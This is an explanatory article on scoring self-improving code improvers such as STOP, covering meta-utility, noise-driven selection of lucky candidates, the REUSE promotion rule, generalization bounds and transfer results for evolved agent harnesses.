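# Scoring a self-improving code improver by the programs it produces

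## Programs that improve programs, including themselves

An improver is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring that code, gets rewrites from the model, and returns the one that scores highest. Because an improver is itself code, a researcher can also run it on its own source, then run the resulting version on itself, and so on. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built such a loop around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. To compare improvers in each round, STOP scores them by the programs they produce on a set of ordinary tasks. Researchers were still studying in late 2026 how closely this score tracks what the loop is supposed to increase.

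### A program that guesses hidden labels

STOP's main test task is a puzzle called learning parity with noise. The scoring code picks a secret subset of ten positions. A string of ten bits is labeled 0 if it contains an even number of ones in the secret positions, and 1 if it contains an odd number. Suppose the secret positions are the second, third and seventh. The string 1011001110 has a 0, a 1 and a 1 there, which makes two ones, so its label is 0. Only those three bits affect the label. A program receives 100 strings with their labels, with about 5% of the labels deliberately wrong, and has to work out the labels of 20 new strings.

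For a version of the puzzle without the wrong labels, Zelikman and colleagues start from a weak program that ignores the examples and flips a coin for each new string, which gets half of them right on average. A good program is also easy to write at this size. Ten positions have only 1,024 subsets, so a program can try every one and count how many of the 100 examples it fits. The true subset will fit about 95 of them and any other about 50. With many more bits this search takes too long, and computer scientists conjecture that no fast method exists, which is why the experiments stay at ten.

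A *utility* is a function that assigns a numerical score to a solution to a task. Here, the solution is the source code of the guessing program, passed as text. The utility runs this code on the examples from several puzzles, each with a different secret subset, and returns the average fraction of labels guessed correctly. Code that fails to run or exceeds the time limit scores zero. The coin flipper therefore scores about 0.5 and the exhaustive search close to 1.

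A *downstream task* is a utility paired with a starting solution. It is called "downstream" because people will eventually use the improver on such tasks. The definition covers more than parity. Other tasks in the STOP experiments include splitting a graph in two to cut as many connections as possible, and finding values that satisfy a long logical formula. Every task needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly, and Zelikman and colleagues concede that many tasks have no such score.

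The improver gets the utility both as a function it can call and as a text description in the prompt. The description is usually the essential parts of the function's source code, which give the model the scoring rule. When the researchers replaced the source code with a plain English description, the model produced non-trivial improvements less often.

In symbols, an improver *I* takes a utility *u*, a starting solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a new solution *s′*:

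*s′* = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*), ideally with *u*(*s′*) much higher than *u*(*s*).

The *seed improver* is the simple version, written by hand, from which the loop starts. The one that Zelikman and colleagues print is about twenty lines of Python, and it works like this:

1. It builds a prompt out of the current solution, the description of the utility and an instruction to return something better. The instruction asks for an idea first and then the code, and wants the main change to be "novel and non-trivial".
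2. It sends the model as many copies of this prompt as its budget allows, at a randomness setting that makes the replies differ.
3. It cuts the code out of each reply and runs the utility on it.
4. It returns the candidate with the highest score.

Given the coin flipper, one reply might train a small neural network and run out of time. Another might use a textbook method that works only if every label is correct. A third might search all the subsets, and that one would get the highest utility score.

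The seed improver has some obvious weaknesses. It chooses only among the new candidates, so it returns a rewrite even if every one is worse than the original. It also does only one round of revision. Some of this simplicity is deliberate. The researchers wanted to leave the model room for its own ideas and to keep the prompt short, since the improver's code would soon have to fit inside a prompt.

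Researchers call code that structures several calls to a language model a *scaffold*. It is ordinary code, and running it does not change the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training). Much of the work from 2026 uses the word "harness" instead. In *RRSI*, Lee (2026) says a harness includes the prompts, control flow, tools, memory and context management around a frozen model. An improver is a scaffold built to raise the score of any program it receives.

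### Running the improver on its own code

The seed improver works the same way whatever the input program is for, so its own twenty lines of code can be passed in as the starting solution. In that call, the same code is both the running program that prompts the model and the text that the model rewrites. The call returns a new improver, which rewrites its own source in the next round. The most common new design that Zelikman and colleagues saw from GPT-4 was beam search, in which the improver keeps a list of its attempts and goes on revising the best few.

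The remaining input is the utility, and it is much less clear what that should be. An improver has no right answers to match, as a parity program does. One could time its code or count its lines, but a short improver isn't valuable in itself. An expert or a second language model could read the code and grade it, but a search procedure can look sophisticated and be useless in practice. GPT-4 wrote many genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate solutions, and a good number of them mutated programs by changing random characters, which hardly ever leaves a program that runs.

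The loop is meant to make an improver better at improving improvers, but it is hard to score an improver on this ability, because doing so requires a way to score the improvers it returns. Zelikman and colleagues remark that it isn't obvious how to define the ability without circularity. They give a non-circular definition in a theoretical appendix, but it takes more computation to evaluate, and they don't use it in their experiments.

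STOP scores an improver by its *meta-utility*, the average utility of the programs it returns for a set of downstream tasks. This avoids circularity because scoring a parity program, for example, requires no judgment about improvers.

There is a good practical case for scoring an improver by the programs it produces. STOP treats the search for an improver as a large one-time effort, after which people can use the result on many tasks, and they will want it to produce good programs. Using the same score to select for self-improvement is a bet. Zelikman and colleagues' intuition is that an improver that does well on downstream code is more likely to be a good scaffold in general, and so to do well on its own code too. The meta-utility is therefore a fairly direct measure of how useful an improver is, but only a proxy for how good it is at self-improvement. They list among the method's limitations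 that the score captures an improver's quality only indirectly.

Any score that steers a search also needs checking against something outside the search. *Training tasks* are those whose scores decide which improver the loop keeps, though no model is trained on them. *Held-out tasks* play no part in that decision. In the parity experiment, the utility used 20 instances of the puzzle during improvement, and the researchers then tested the resulting improvers on 50 new instances. This is a milder test than a new kind of task would be, because the puzzle is the same.

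*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 114 studies of self-improving systems and distinguishes more generally between a *development score*, which guides the loop's choices, and an *audit*, a separate measurement that has no influence on them. The paper requires an audit to use fresh tasks and a grader free of the development score's systematic errors. This is easy for parity because the scoring code holds the true labels. It is harder when a language model does the grading, since a model that overrates long answers during development will overrate them again in the audit. The paper cites a robotics study in which the two measurements disagreed. One change after another passed the loop's own tests, but the robot never managed the target task.

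### What gets better and what stays fixed

When someone reports that a loop like this works, they may mean that the solution improved or that the improver did. Replacing the coin flipper with a search over all subsets gives a better *solution*, but the improver that found it may be the same as before. The *improver* has got better if, for example, a beam-search version replaces the seed improver and finds better parity programs from the same coin flipper with the same number of calls to the model. The *language model* doesn't change, since the same dated release of GPT-4 handled every round.

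Keeping the starting program and the number of calls the same matters because scores can rise even when nobody has improved the improver. An old improver may well find a better solution if it has a bigger budget, starts from a better program, or uses a newer model.

Zelikman and colleagues state that STOP "is not full recursive self-improvement" because the model stays fixed. In full recursive self-improvement, a system revises every part of itself, including the part that does the revising. In STOP, GPT-4 does most of the revising. The loop can change how the code calls GPT-4 and uses the replies, but it can't make GPT-4 a better programmer. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation, and think it plausible that later systems will include fine-tuning, meaning further training of the model's weights, in the loop.

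The idea of a self-improving machine is much older than language models. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. In the same year, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

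Neither of them presented a program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis came closer to a design. He wanted a learning system to treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. The system would also apply those strategies to themselves. He thought the computers available to him were far too weak for this. His later *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

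STOP, which appeared in October 2023, tests rewrites and scores them instead of requiring a proof, so any round may leave the improver worse. Language models made this trial and error practical. Much of the earlier theory drew programs at random or listed them without regard to the goal, and almost all such programs are worthless. A language model is given the goal in its prompt, and a fair share of the programs it writes at least run.

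Three years later, papers about such loops were common. Chen and colleagues found 173 papers on the preprint server arXiv, posted by 17 October 2026, that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of these, 106 had been posted since the start of September. Not all 173 describe a working system. A broader survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that improve themselves in some way.

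## Noise in the score and the selection of lucky improvers

An improver run twice on the same parity task will usually return two different programs with different scores. The meta-utility averages such scores, so it is only an estimate, and an improver can score high by luck. Zelikman and colleagues give this randomness as one reason STOP's improvers may not get steadily better within a run. Luck is a bigger problem in a loop than in a single measurement because the loop keeps whichever version scored highest.

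### Where the variation comes from

Suppose a researcher draws *n* tasks from a wide pool, runs an improver *k* times on each, and tests every resulting program on *m* random instances (puzzles, in the parity task).

The average depends partly on which tasks came up, since an improver that does well on parity may do badly at splitting graphs. Call this the task variance, *T*. It also depends on what the language model happened to write, which may be an exhaustive search on one run and a slow neural network on the next. That is the run variance, *R*. Finally, a decent program may meet an unlucky batch of puzzles, which gives the test variance, *E*. If these effects are independent, the variances add up:

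variance of the average = *T*/*n* + *R*/(*nk*) + *E*/(*nkm*)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a two-part version of this sum for ordinary benchmarks. "Data noise" comes from which questions are drawn, and "prediction noise" comes from the model's varying answers to the same question.

For the parity experiment, STOP averages over five identical copies of one task, with 20 puzzles in each test. That makes *n* = 1, *k* = 5 and *m* = 20, and the variance is *T* + *R*/5 + *E*/100. (This assumes that every call to the utility makes up new puzzles. If all five copies shared one fixed set of 20, they would share much of the test error too.)

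The copies reduce the run and test variance but not the task variance. Their scores can't be used to estimate the task variance either, because all five share the same task. The spread among the scores would look the same whether the improver was good at everything or only at parity. Wang illustrates this with a model that answers true-or-false questions without any randomness and gets half of them right. Rerunning it on the same 100 questions gives 50 every time, but a new set of 100 would typically shift the score by about 5.

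The task variance matters to someone who wants a general improver, but not to someone who only wants parity programs. Even the bound that Zelikman and colleagues prove for new tasks assumes that the tasks are drawn independently, so it doesn't cover copies of the same task.

Suppose, for illustration, that on a single task the quality of the returned program has a standard deviation of 10 points from run to run, and a program's accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points from puzzle to puzzle. A test on 20 puzzles then has a standard error of 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. The score from one run has a variance of 10² + 4.5², or about 120. Averaging five runs reduces the variance to 24, which gives a standard error of about 4.9 points. The difference between two improvers measured this way has a standard error of √(24 + 24), or about 6.9 points, so one would have to beat the other by about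 14 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

Even an unlimited number of puzzles would only reduce the error from 4.9 to 4.5, because most of it comes from variation in what the model writes. Ten runs instead of five would reduce the error to 3.5.

A run-to-run spread of 10 points is plausible. Zelikman and colleagues ran two simple improvers ten times each for comparison. The first made a single attempt and averaged 49.6% (±3.5 points). The second, a greedy improver that kept building on its best program, averaged 64.2% (±0.9 points). If those margins are standard errors, as in the paper's main chart, scores varied from run to run by about 11 points for the first improver and about 3 for the second.

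Running both improvers on the same tasks makes a comparison more precise, because a hard task lowers both scores and its difficulty cancels out of the difference. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems need a gap of about 11 points to be told apart if the analysis ignores the pairing. They need only 2 to 4 points if it compares them problem by problem and averages over repeated answers. STOP already pairs its comparisons, because every candidate faces the same task. But pairing removes only the task's difficulty, so if one improver happens to suit parity, that advantage stays in the difference.

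Small differences between improvers are hard to detect with only a few runs of each. A test of two improvers for the agent AIDE², with three runs each, ended with scores of 0.780 and 0.782, and its researchers reported the result as inconclusive.

### How a loop selects for luck

Chen and colleagues work out what a loop would report if none of its proposals were better than the seed improver. Suppose the seed and 99 proposals are all equally good. The loop scores each one once, starting with the seed, and accepts any proposal that beats the best score so far.

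The loop accepts the tenth proposal only if it has the highest of the eleven scores seen by then. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/11. By the same reasoning, it accepts the first proposal with probability 1/2 and the last with probability 1/100. The expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2.

The reported gain is the highest score minus the seed's own score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good candidates will on average score 2.5 standard errors above its true quality. With the standard error of 4.9 points from the example above, the reported gain would be about 12 points, although an independent test of the final improver would on average show no gain.

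| Proposals, none better than the seed | Expected acceptances | Expected false gain, in standard errors | False gain in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 10 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 16 points |

Nearly half of the 4.2 acceptances come in the first ten proposals, and then they become rare. A chart of the best score therefore rises quickly and levels off, much as it would if the loop were making real progress with diminishing returns.

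An improver with a lucky score can also keep better ones from replacing it. If its score is 12 points too high, a proposal that is truly 5 points better must score at least 7 points too high to replace it, which happens less than a tenth of the time in the example.

In practice, proposals differ in quality, so loops are rarely this bad. If true quality varies between proposals by about as much as the error in their scores, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average proposal is real.

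The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every candidate. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, and Chen and colleagues call the result a reference point, not a bound. Candidates scored on the same puzzles share some of their error, since a hard batch lowers every score. The shared part cancels when the loop compares them. If half of the error variance is shared, the loop still accepts about 4.2 proposals, because the ranking depends only on the other half, but the false gain falls from 12 points to about 9. If the errors are identical, every score is tied and the loop accepts nothing.

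Unequal errors have the opposite effect, because selecting the highest score favors candidates whose scores vary more. Suppose there are ten improvers like the single-attempt one above, each averaging 49.6% with a spread of 11 points. If their scores are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores would average about 67%, above the greedy improver's 64.2%. A loop could easily pick one of them over the greedy improver, which is better and steadier.

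STOP is open to this kind of error. One of the improvers that Zelikman and colleagues print, produced after ten rounds, scores each new solution once and keeps the three with the highest scores. When the solution is itself an improver, that score is a single noisy measurement of its meta-utility. The loop may therefore have pursued the wrong designs because of lucky scores, but that luck did not carry over into the researchers' tests of the resulting improvers, which used new runs on new puzzles.

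*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows the selection effect in real data. Four AI agents trained a small language model for 104 hours, scoring versions of it on six tasks as they went. They were searching over trained models rather than improvers, but they kept the best scores in the same way. From the second day, the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about three times in a thousand.

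The first scores were only 0.4 points too high on average, and at most 1.1. That was still enough to change a headline. The highest single score of the campaign was 66.9, which beats the 66.4 of the model developer's own tuned version. The model that the agents finally submitted averaged 66.1 over three evaluations, which doesn't. (A later measurement with longer outputs put it ahead, 67.3 to 66.5, also within the margin of error.)

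### What the remedies cost

A loop can rescore the current improver whenever it compares that improver with a new proposal. This takes one more meta-utility evaluation per round and removes the luck in the old score from the comparison. Rescoring alone, though, makes the loop accept far more proposals. When two equally good improvers both get fresh scores, each wins half the time, so the loop above would accept about 50 of its 99 useless proposals instead of 4. Replacing an improver with an equally good one does no harm, but the loop will also accept many proposals that are slightly worse.

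Repeating the evaluation reduces the error, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. In the example, running each candidate 20 times instead of five would cut the false gain to about 6 points and increase the total for 99 proposals from 495 improver runs to 1,980, each with many calls to the language model. Repeating the evaluation only for the leading candidates takes fewer runs. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' campaign scored 174 versions of their model and re-evaluated 23. In the STOP experiments, GPT-4 wrote improvers that use a similar idea. They treat the choice between candidates as a bandit problem, a standard model of choosing among slot machines with uncertain payouts, where the player tries the promising machines more often.

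A noise-aware rule accepts a proposal only if its lead is large compared with the error. *AgentAssemble* (2026), a system that builds jointed 3D objects and revises the written skill that guides its work, tries each new version three times on each of 40 objects. It calculates the difference from the current version on each object and accepts the new version only if the mean difference exceeds 1.5 standard errors. The current version runs again in every round, and its results accumulate. If a rejected version came close to the threshold, both it and the current version get three more tries per object. The one version retested this way was rejected again.

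Each candidate therefore requires at least 120 sessions. A threshold of 1.5 also lets through about 7% of candidates that are no better. That is tolerable over a few rounds, but over 99 proposals it would mean about seven false acceptances.

A null control measures the false gain directly. The researcher runs the whole loop again with proposals that can't help, such as copies of the seed improver with the variables renamed, and sees how far the best score rises anyway. Another version shuffles the scores among the candidates, so the choice no longer depends on their quality. Unlike the formula, a null control doesn't require assuming that errors are independent, but it can take as much computation as the original experiment. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' sample that call their own system recursively self-improving, only 17 report a null control and only 17 report a noise-aware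 rule.

### A promotion rule for reused tasks

The remedies above don't prevent overfitting when a loop uses the same tasks for many decisions. Later proposals are based on earlier scores, which partly reflect quirks of the tasks. After enough rounds, a proposal may fit those quirks without being any better in general. An ordinary significance test can't detect this because it assumes that the proposal was designed without the test data. The standard correction for running many tests, which divides the permitted error among them, relies on the same assumption.

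Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a rule called REUSE for this situation. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, it works as follows:

1. Before the search starts, the researchers draw a set of evaluation tasks and hide it from the proposer, the model that writes the candidates.
2. In each round, the proposer writes up to *K* candidates. It may use separate development data and the record of past promotions.
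3. The current system and each candidate attempt every evaluation task, and REUSE looks only at the tasks where one passes and the other fails. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these with a probability of at most one half. REUSE calculates how likely a fair coin would be to give it as many wins or more.
4. It promotes a candidate only if that probability is below a threshold. If several candidates qualify, it takes the one with the largest gain.
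5. The proposer learns which candidate won, or that none did. It never sees a score.

Since the proposer sees only the decisions, one can count everything it could have learned from the hidden tasks. Suppose *p* promotions took place in the first *t* − 1 rounds. There are C(*t* − 1, *p*) ways to choose the rounds in which they happened and *K* possible winners in each, which makes C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ possible records. For any one of these records, the next candidates would be the same whatever the hidden tasks were, so the coin-toss test is valid for them. REUSE divides its total error allowance α among all the comparisons that could arise under any record. Each comparison in round *t* gets

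δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

These shares never add up to more than α. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. The paper's experiments split each share equally between the promotion test and a lower bound on the size of the gain.

The thresholds quickly become strict. Suppose each round has eight candidates, and a candidate and the current system differ on 100 tasks. An ordinary 5% test would require the candidate to win 59 of them. REUSE requires 67 in the first round and 80 in the tenth, after two promotions.

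Sun and colleagues show why the rule has to get stricter. They construct a proposer that sees only the promotion decisions and still defeats a broad class of more lenient rules. It adds a random quirk to each small improvement and records which quirks win promotion, since those tend to suit the hidden tasks. It then combines the winning quirks in a candidate with no real advantage, which passes because the small pieces of luck add up.

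In a practical test, the researchers had a small language model tune a program that predicts forest types from map data. The model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. The promotion rules used 2,000 hidden examples, and the researchers used another 50,000 to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. The table gives totals over 30 runs for each rule.

| Rule for promoting a candidate | Promotions | False promotions | Average true gain at the end |
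|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain on the hidden examples | 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| The same, with edits to any of the four best versions | 429 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| 5% significance test for each candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% divided among all 1,600 possible tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

About a fifth of the promotions under the simplest rule were false. Using five times as many hidden examples only reduced the number of false promotions from 75 to 71. REUSE made each promotion trustworthy, but in this experiment it did not produce a better final program than the simplest rule. That rule's false steps were small, and its real improvements outweighed them over 200 rounds.

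The experiment also does not show that adapting to the hidden tasks caused the false promotions. The rule that divides 5% among 1,600 tests does not account for such adaptation, yet it also made no false promotions. Sun and colleagues cite earlier studies of reused benchmarks, which often found less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts.

REUSE first screened candidates on a separate development set of 20,000 examples. In ten further runs, only about four candidates per run reached the hidden examples. A variant that tested one candidate on the hidden examples in every round promoted only about one candidate per run.

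An improver can seldom be tested on that much data. Testing a classifier on one more example takes almost no computation, but testing an improver on one more task means running it again, including all its calls to the language model. With five pass/fail tasks, the probability of a candidate winning all five by coin toss is 1/32, or about 3%. The first-round threshold with eight candidates is below 0.1%, so REUSE could never promote anything. STOP also lets the improver call its scoring function freely, so a loop with REUSE would need one set of tasks for those calls and a second, hidden set for deciding promotions. The hidden tasks would have to be drawn independently from the pool of tasks that the improver is meant for, and the guarantee would cover only that pool.

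## Whether a high training score carries over to new tasks

An improver with a high, accurately measured training score can still do badly on other tasks. A thousand runs on parity, for example, would only show how well it does on parity. People who want to use it on other problems need to know how it does on fresh tasks from the same pool as the training tasks, or on tasks of a different kind. Zelikman and colleagues prove a theorem about fresh tasks from the same pool and report an experiment on tasks of a different kind.

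### A bound that covers every possible improver

The theorem, the paper's Lemma 1, compares two averages that both lie between 0 and 1. The training score *û*(*I*) is the meta-utility of improver *I* on *n* training tasks. The true score *ū*(*I*) is its expected utility on a task drawn from the whole pool. An improver is a string of at most *l* characters over an alphabet Σ with |Σ| symbols.

Suppose the *n* tasks are independent draws from the pool. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training score and the true score differ by less than ε for every one of those strings at once, where

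ε = √[(*l* ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

The proof takes three steps.

1. Take a single improver, fixed before anyone draws the tasks. Its training score is an average of *n* independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its expected value, gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−2*n*ε²) that the two scores differ by ε or more.
2. Put in the value of ε. Then 2*n*ε² equals 2*l* ln|Σ| + 2 ln(1/δ), and the probability becomes 2δ² / |Σ|²ˡ.
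3. Add up this probability over all the strings. There are fewer than |Σ|ˡ⁺¹ of them, so the chance that any one is off by ε or more is below 2δ² / |Σ|ˡ⁻¹. With at least two symbols and *l* at least 2, that is at most δ², which is no more than δ.

The second step of the paper's proof has the wrong exponents, with |Σ|²ˡ in the numerator instead of the denominator. The lemma itself is correct.

If the lemma's guarantee holds, the improver with the best training score has a true score less than 2ε below that of the best available improver. Its true score is less than ε below its training score, which is at least as high as the best improver's training score. The best improver's training score is, in turn, less than ε below its own true score.

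### How many tasks the guarantee takes

The number of possible strings is a problem for the lemma. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) points out, in discussing a similar bound, that 128 symbols already give about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters. The lemma uses only the logarithm of the number of strings, but even the logarithm is large for a program of realistic length.

For an improver of up to 2,000 characters, about forty lines of Python, and 95% confidence, *l* ln|Σ| is 2,000 × 4.85, or about 9,704, and ln(1/δ) adds only 3. An error of 0.1 requires 9,707 / 0.01, or about 970,000 independent tasks. With five tasks, ε is 44. Two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the lemma is uninformative until there are nearly 10,000 tasks.

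The third step of the proof is looser than necessary, and a sharper calculation halves the number of tasks needed, to about 485,000. By the same calculation, a short list of improvers needs far fewer tasks. For a list of *N*, the number needed is ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ε²).

| What the guarantee covers | Independent tasks needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| One improver, fixed before the tasks are drawn | 185 |
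| 100 improvers, fixed before the tasks are drawn | 415 |
| Every program of up to 2,000 characters | 485,000 |

A loop that scores 100 candidates can't use the second row, because the model writes later candidates after the earlier ones are scored, and it would have written other programs if the tasks had been different. For example, a candidate might contain a table of answers to the training tasks. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a table written in advance, which is very unlikely to match the tasks drawn, but a table written after looking at the tasks always matches. The sum in the third step therefore has to include every program that could have been among the 100. Lemma 1 is valid here only because it includes every program.

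A loop that passes on little information about the tasks falls in between. Suppose each round has five candidates, and the tasks influence the next five only by determining which candidate wins. If the language model's random choices are held fixed, four rounds can reach at most 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 candidates, and about 520 tasks would cover them all. REUSE counts the possible histories of a search in the same way. STOP's later improvers score and revise several candidates within a round, so the scores have many more ways to influence later candidates.

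Instead of treating all strings alike, *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) gives each program a share of the permitted error proportional to the probability *p* that a language model assigns to it. The term ln(1/*p*) then replaces the logarithm of the number of programs. The paper's theorem is about programs that fit every training example, but the same idea works for Lemma 1. If the model gave each token of a 500-token improver a typical probability of 60%, about 13,000 tasks would be enough. The probabilities must come from a model that has not seen the scores.

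An improver trained on five tasks may still do well on others, because the lemma limits only the worst case. A search that isn't designed to exploit its training tasks may do much better than that. Testing the finished improver on new tasks gives a guarantee with the fewest tasks, because by then it is a single program and the first row applies. A margin of 0.1 takes 185 tasks, however long the program is and however the loop found it.

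### Independent draws from an unchanged pool

The lemma makes two assumptions about the tasks. The first is that they are drawn independently from a pool. STOP uses five copies of the parity task, which amount to a single draw and so don't meet this assumption. If the pool were defined to contain only parity, the copies would count as five independent draws, but the guarantee would cover only parity.

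The second assumption is that future tasks come from the same pool as the training tasks, in the same proportions. Having many training tasks does not help if people later use the improver on something else. If the pool consists of small algorithmic puzzles, a high score on even a million of them does not guarantee that the improver will be good at repairing bugs in a large code base.

The two assumptions can fail separately, and each needs a different test. Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark shows whether an improver has been fitted to the particular tasks it trained on. Only testing on a different benchmark can show whether it has been fitted to features shared by all the first benchmark's tasks, such as their format or grading.

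### Hiding the tasks from the model

Zelikman and colleagues have another reason to expect their improvers to carry over to new tasks. When GPT-4 rewrites the improver, its prompt contains the improver's code and a "grey-box" description of the meta-utility, which describes the score as an average over downstream tasks but leaves out the tasks. The improver's own prompt to the model is a template with blanks for the task and solution. Nothing GPT-4 is shown identifies the training task as parity, so it can't write parity tricks into the improver except by chance.

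The prompt describes the training score as an average over tasks without listing them, and this description also fits the true score. A model that works from the description alone is in effect optimizing both. If the prompt listed the tasks, a long enough improver could store a good solution to each and return it. The researchers compare this risk to that of neural networks with more parameters than training examples.

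The argument is sound for what GPT-4 writes in a single round, but not for which improvers the loop keeps. If one of several general-looking improvers suits parity better, perhaps because its prompts favor short and fast programs, it will score highest and the next round will start from it. The tasks influence the result through this selection even though no prompt mentions them. Hiding the tasks reduces the ways to overfit, but a test on new tasks is still necessary.

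### STOP's transfer test

For that test, Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers from the noisy-parity experiment, produced after four rounds, and ran it unchanged on five new tasks. In string grid distance, which comes from a programming contest, a program must find a string at a given distance from another. In quadratic assignment, it must assign facilities to locations at low cost, here with preferences for certain locations. 3SAT is the logical-formula task, maxcut is the graph-splitting task, and the fifth task is parity with no wrong labels. The table gives the average score of the starting solution and of the programs each improver returned.

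| New task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Selected improver | Difference between improvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | 12.4 points |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.5 points |
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | 53.9 points |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 15.5 points |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 22.4 points |

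The selected improver did better on all five new tasks, but the gains were very uneven. On 3SAT, where a program has ten milliseconds to solve a formula with 50 variables, the success rate more than tripled. On quadratic assignment, neither improver achieved much. The table has no error bars, so the selected improver's 1.5-point lead there could easily be noise.

The researchers chose the improver for its results on noisy parity, so its parity score is probably somewhat too high, as any winner's score tends to be. They did not use the new tasks to choose it, so the selection does not inflate its scores on those tasks. The experiment therefore shows that STOP can produce an improver that beats the seed on tasks it never trained on.

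The choice limits what the table shows about STOP in general. A typical run may produce an improver that transfers less well, or not at all. Finding out would require testing the final improver from every run and reporting the average. The table also covers only five tasks, which are fairly similar. Each requires a short Python function that a computer can score in a fraction of a second, and one closely resembles the training task.

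Some of the selected improver's gain seems to come from making more attempts at each task. The seed improver sends GPT-4 one batch of prompts. The selected improver's code, which the paper prints, sends three batches, each at a different randomness setting, and returns the best program from all of them, while staying within the permitted number of calls. More attempts should help on almost any task with a reliable score, so this part of the gain would carry over easily to new tasks. Anyone could also get it by running the seed improver three times.

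### Evidence from agent scaffolds in 2026

Later researchers have run much larger tests of this kind, mostly on coding and office agents. In these systems the scaffold attempts the tasks itself instead of returning a program for each, but a loop still keeps the version with the best training score. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their work as recursive self-improvement and found that 60% report results on tasks not used for any selection. In a random sample coded by hand, 45% of such studies did.

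The most informative of these experiments is in *RRSI*, where Xia and colleagues evolved the harness of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. They used 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark for training and held out another 40. They then ran the finished harnesses on three benchmarks of other professional work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

They compared their own method with an unregularized loop that simply keeps whatever scores best. Regularization is the general name in machine learning for restrictions that keep a system from fitting its training data too closely. RRSI places some of these restrictions on the proposals:

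- A candidate may combine at most three separate edits in the first round, and the limit falls to one by the end. Large bundles can fit more quirks of the training tasks, and nobody can tell which edit helped.
- The model that writes the proposals sees a record of every earlier edit and its result, so it need not retry ideas that failed.
- If progress stalls for three rounds, one of the two candidates in the next round has to change a part of the harness that the search has not touched yet.
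- Parts that have produced no measured gain for several rounds go on a list for deletion.

Other measures affect which candidates the loop accepts. Before scoring, a second model reads the proposed code and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The researchers score the unchanged harness several times to measure the noise, and the loop rejects a candidate that falls below the best score so far by more than that amount. A candidate that uses more tokens must also score correspondingly higher. In the coding version of the experiment, for instance, a candidate that passed seven more test runs could use up to 185% more tokens.

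| Harness | Training tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Average on three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evolution | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Unregularized loop | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Without the limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Without the limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

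Of the four evolved versions, the unregularized loop reached the highest training score but gained only 0.6 points on the other benchmarks. RRSI gained 1.1 points in training and 3.9 on the other benchmarks. The order of the four by training score is exactly the reverse of their order on the other benchmarks, so choosing by training score would have picked the version that transferred worst.

The middle column shows that on unseen legal tasks, the unregularized harness kept 2.0 of its 3.4 points, and all four versions ended within half a point of each other. This complicates the usual account of overfitting, because the harness had mostly learned things that hold across this benchmark but not for other work. In terms of Lemma 1, drawing new tasks from the same pool did little harm, and most of the harm came from switching to a different pool.

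The contents of the harnesses support this reading. Xia and colleagues also ran four earlier methods on the same tasks. The one with the highest training score, 93.0, added 730 words of working instructions that named no task but restated the benchmark's grading scheme. Another accumulated about 8,500 words of procedures, some only for documents with tracked changes. It scored 91.1 in training and 38.0 on the other benchmarks, below the harness it started from. RRSI accepted only four edits in 20 rounds, all of them checks that are useful whatever the file is about. One makes the agent check its coverage before finishing, and the other three inspect the file it has just written, for example for missing source values.

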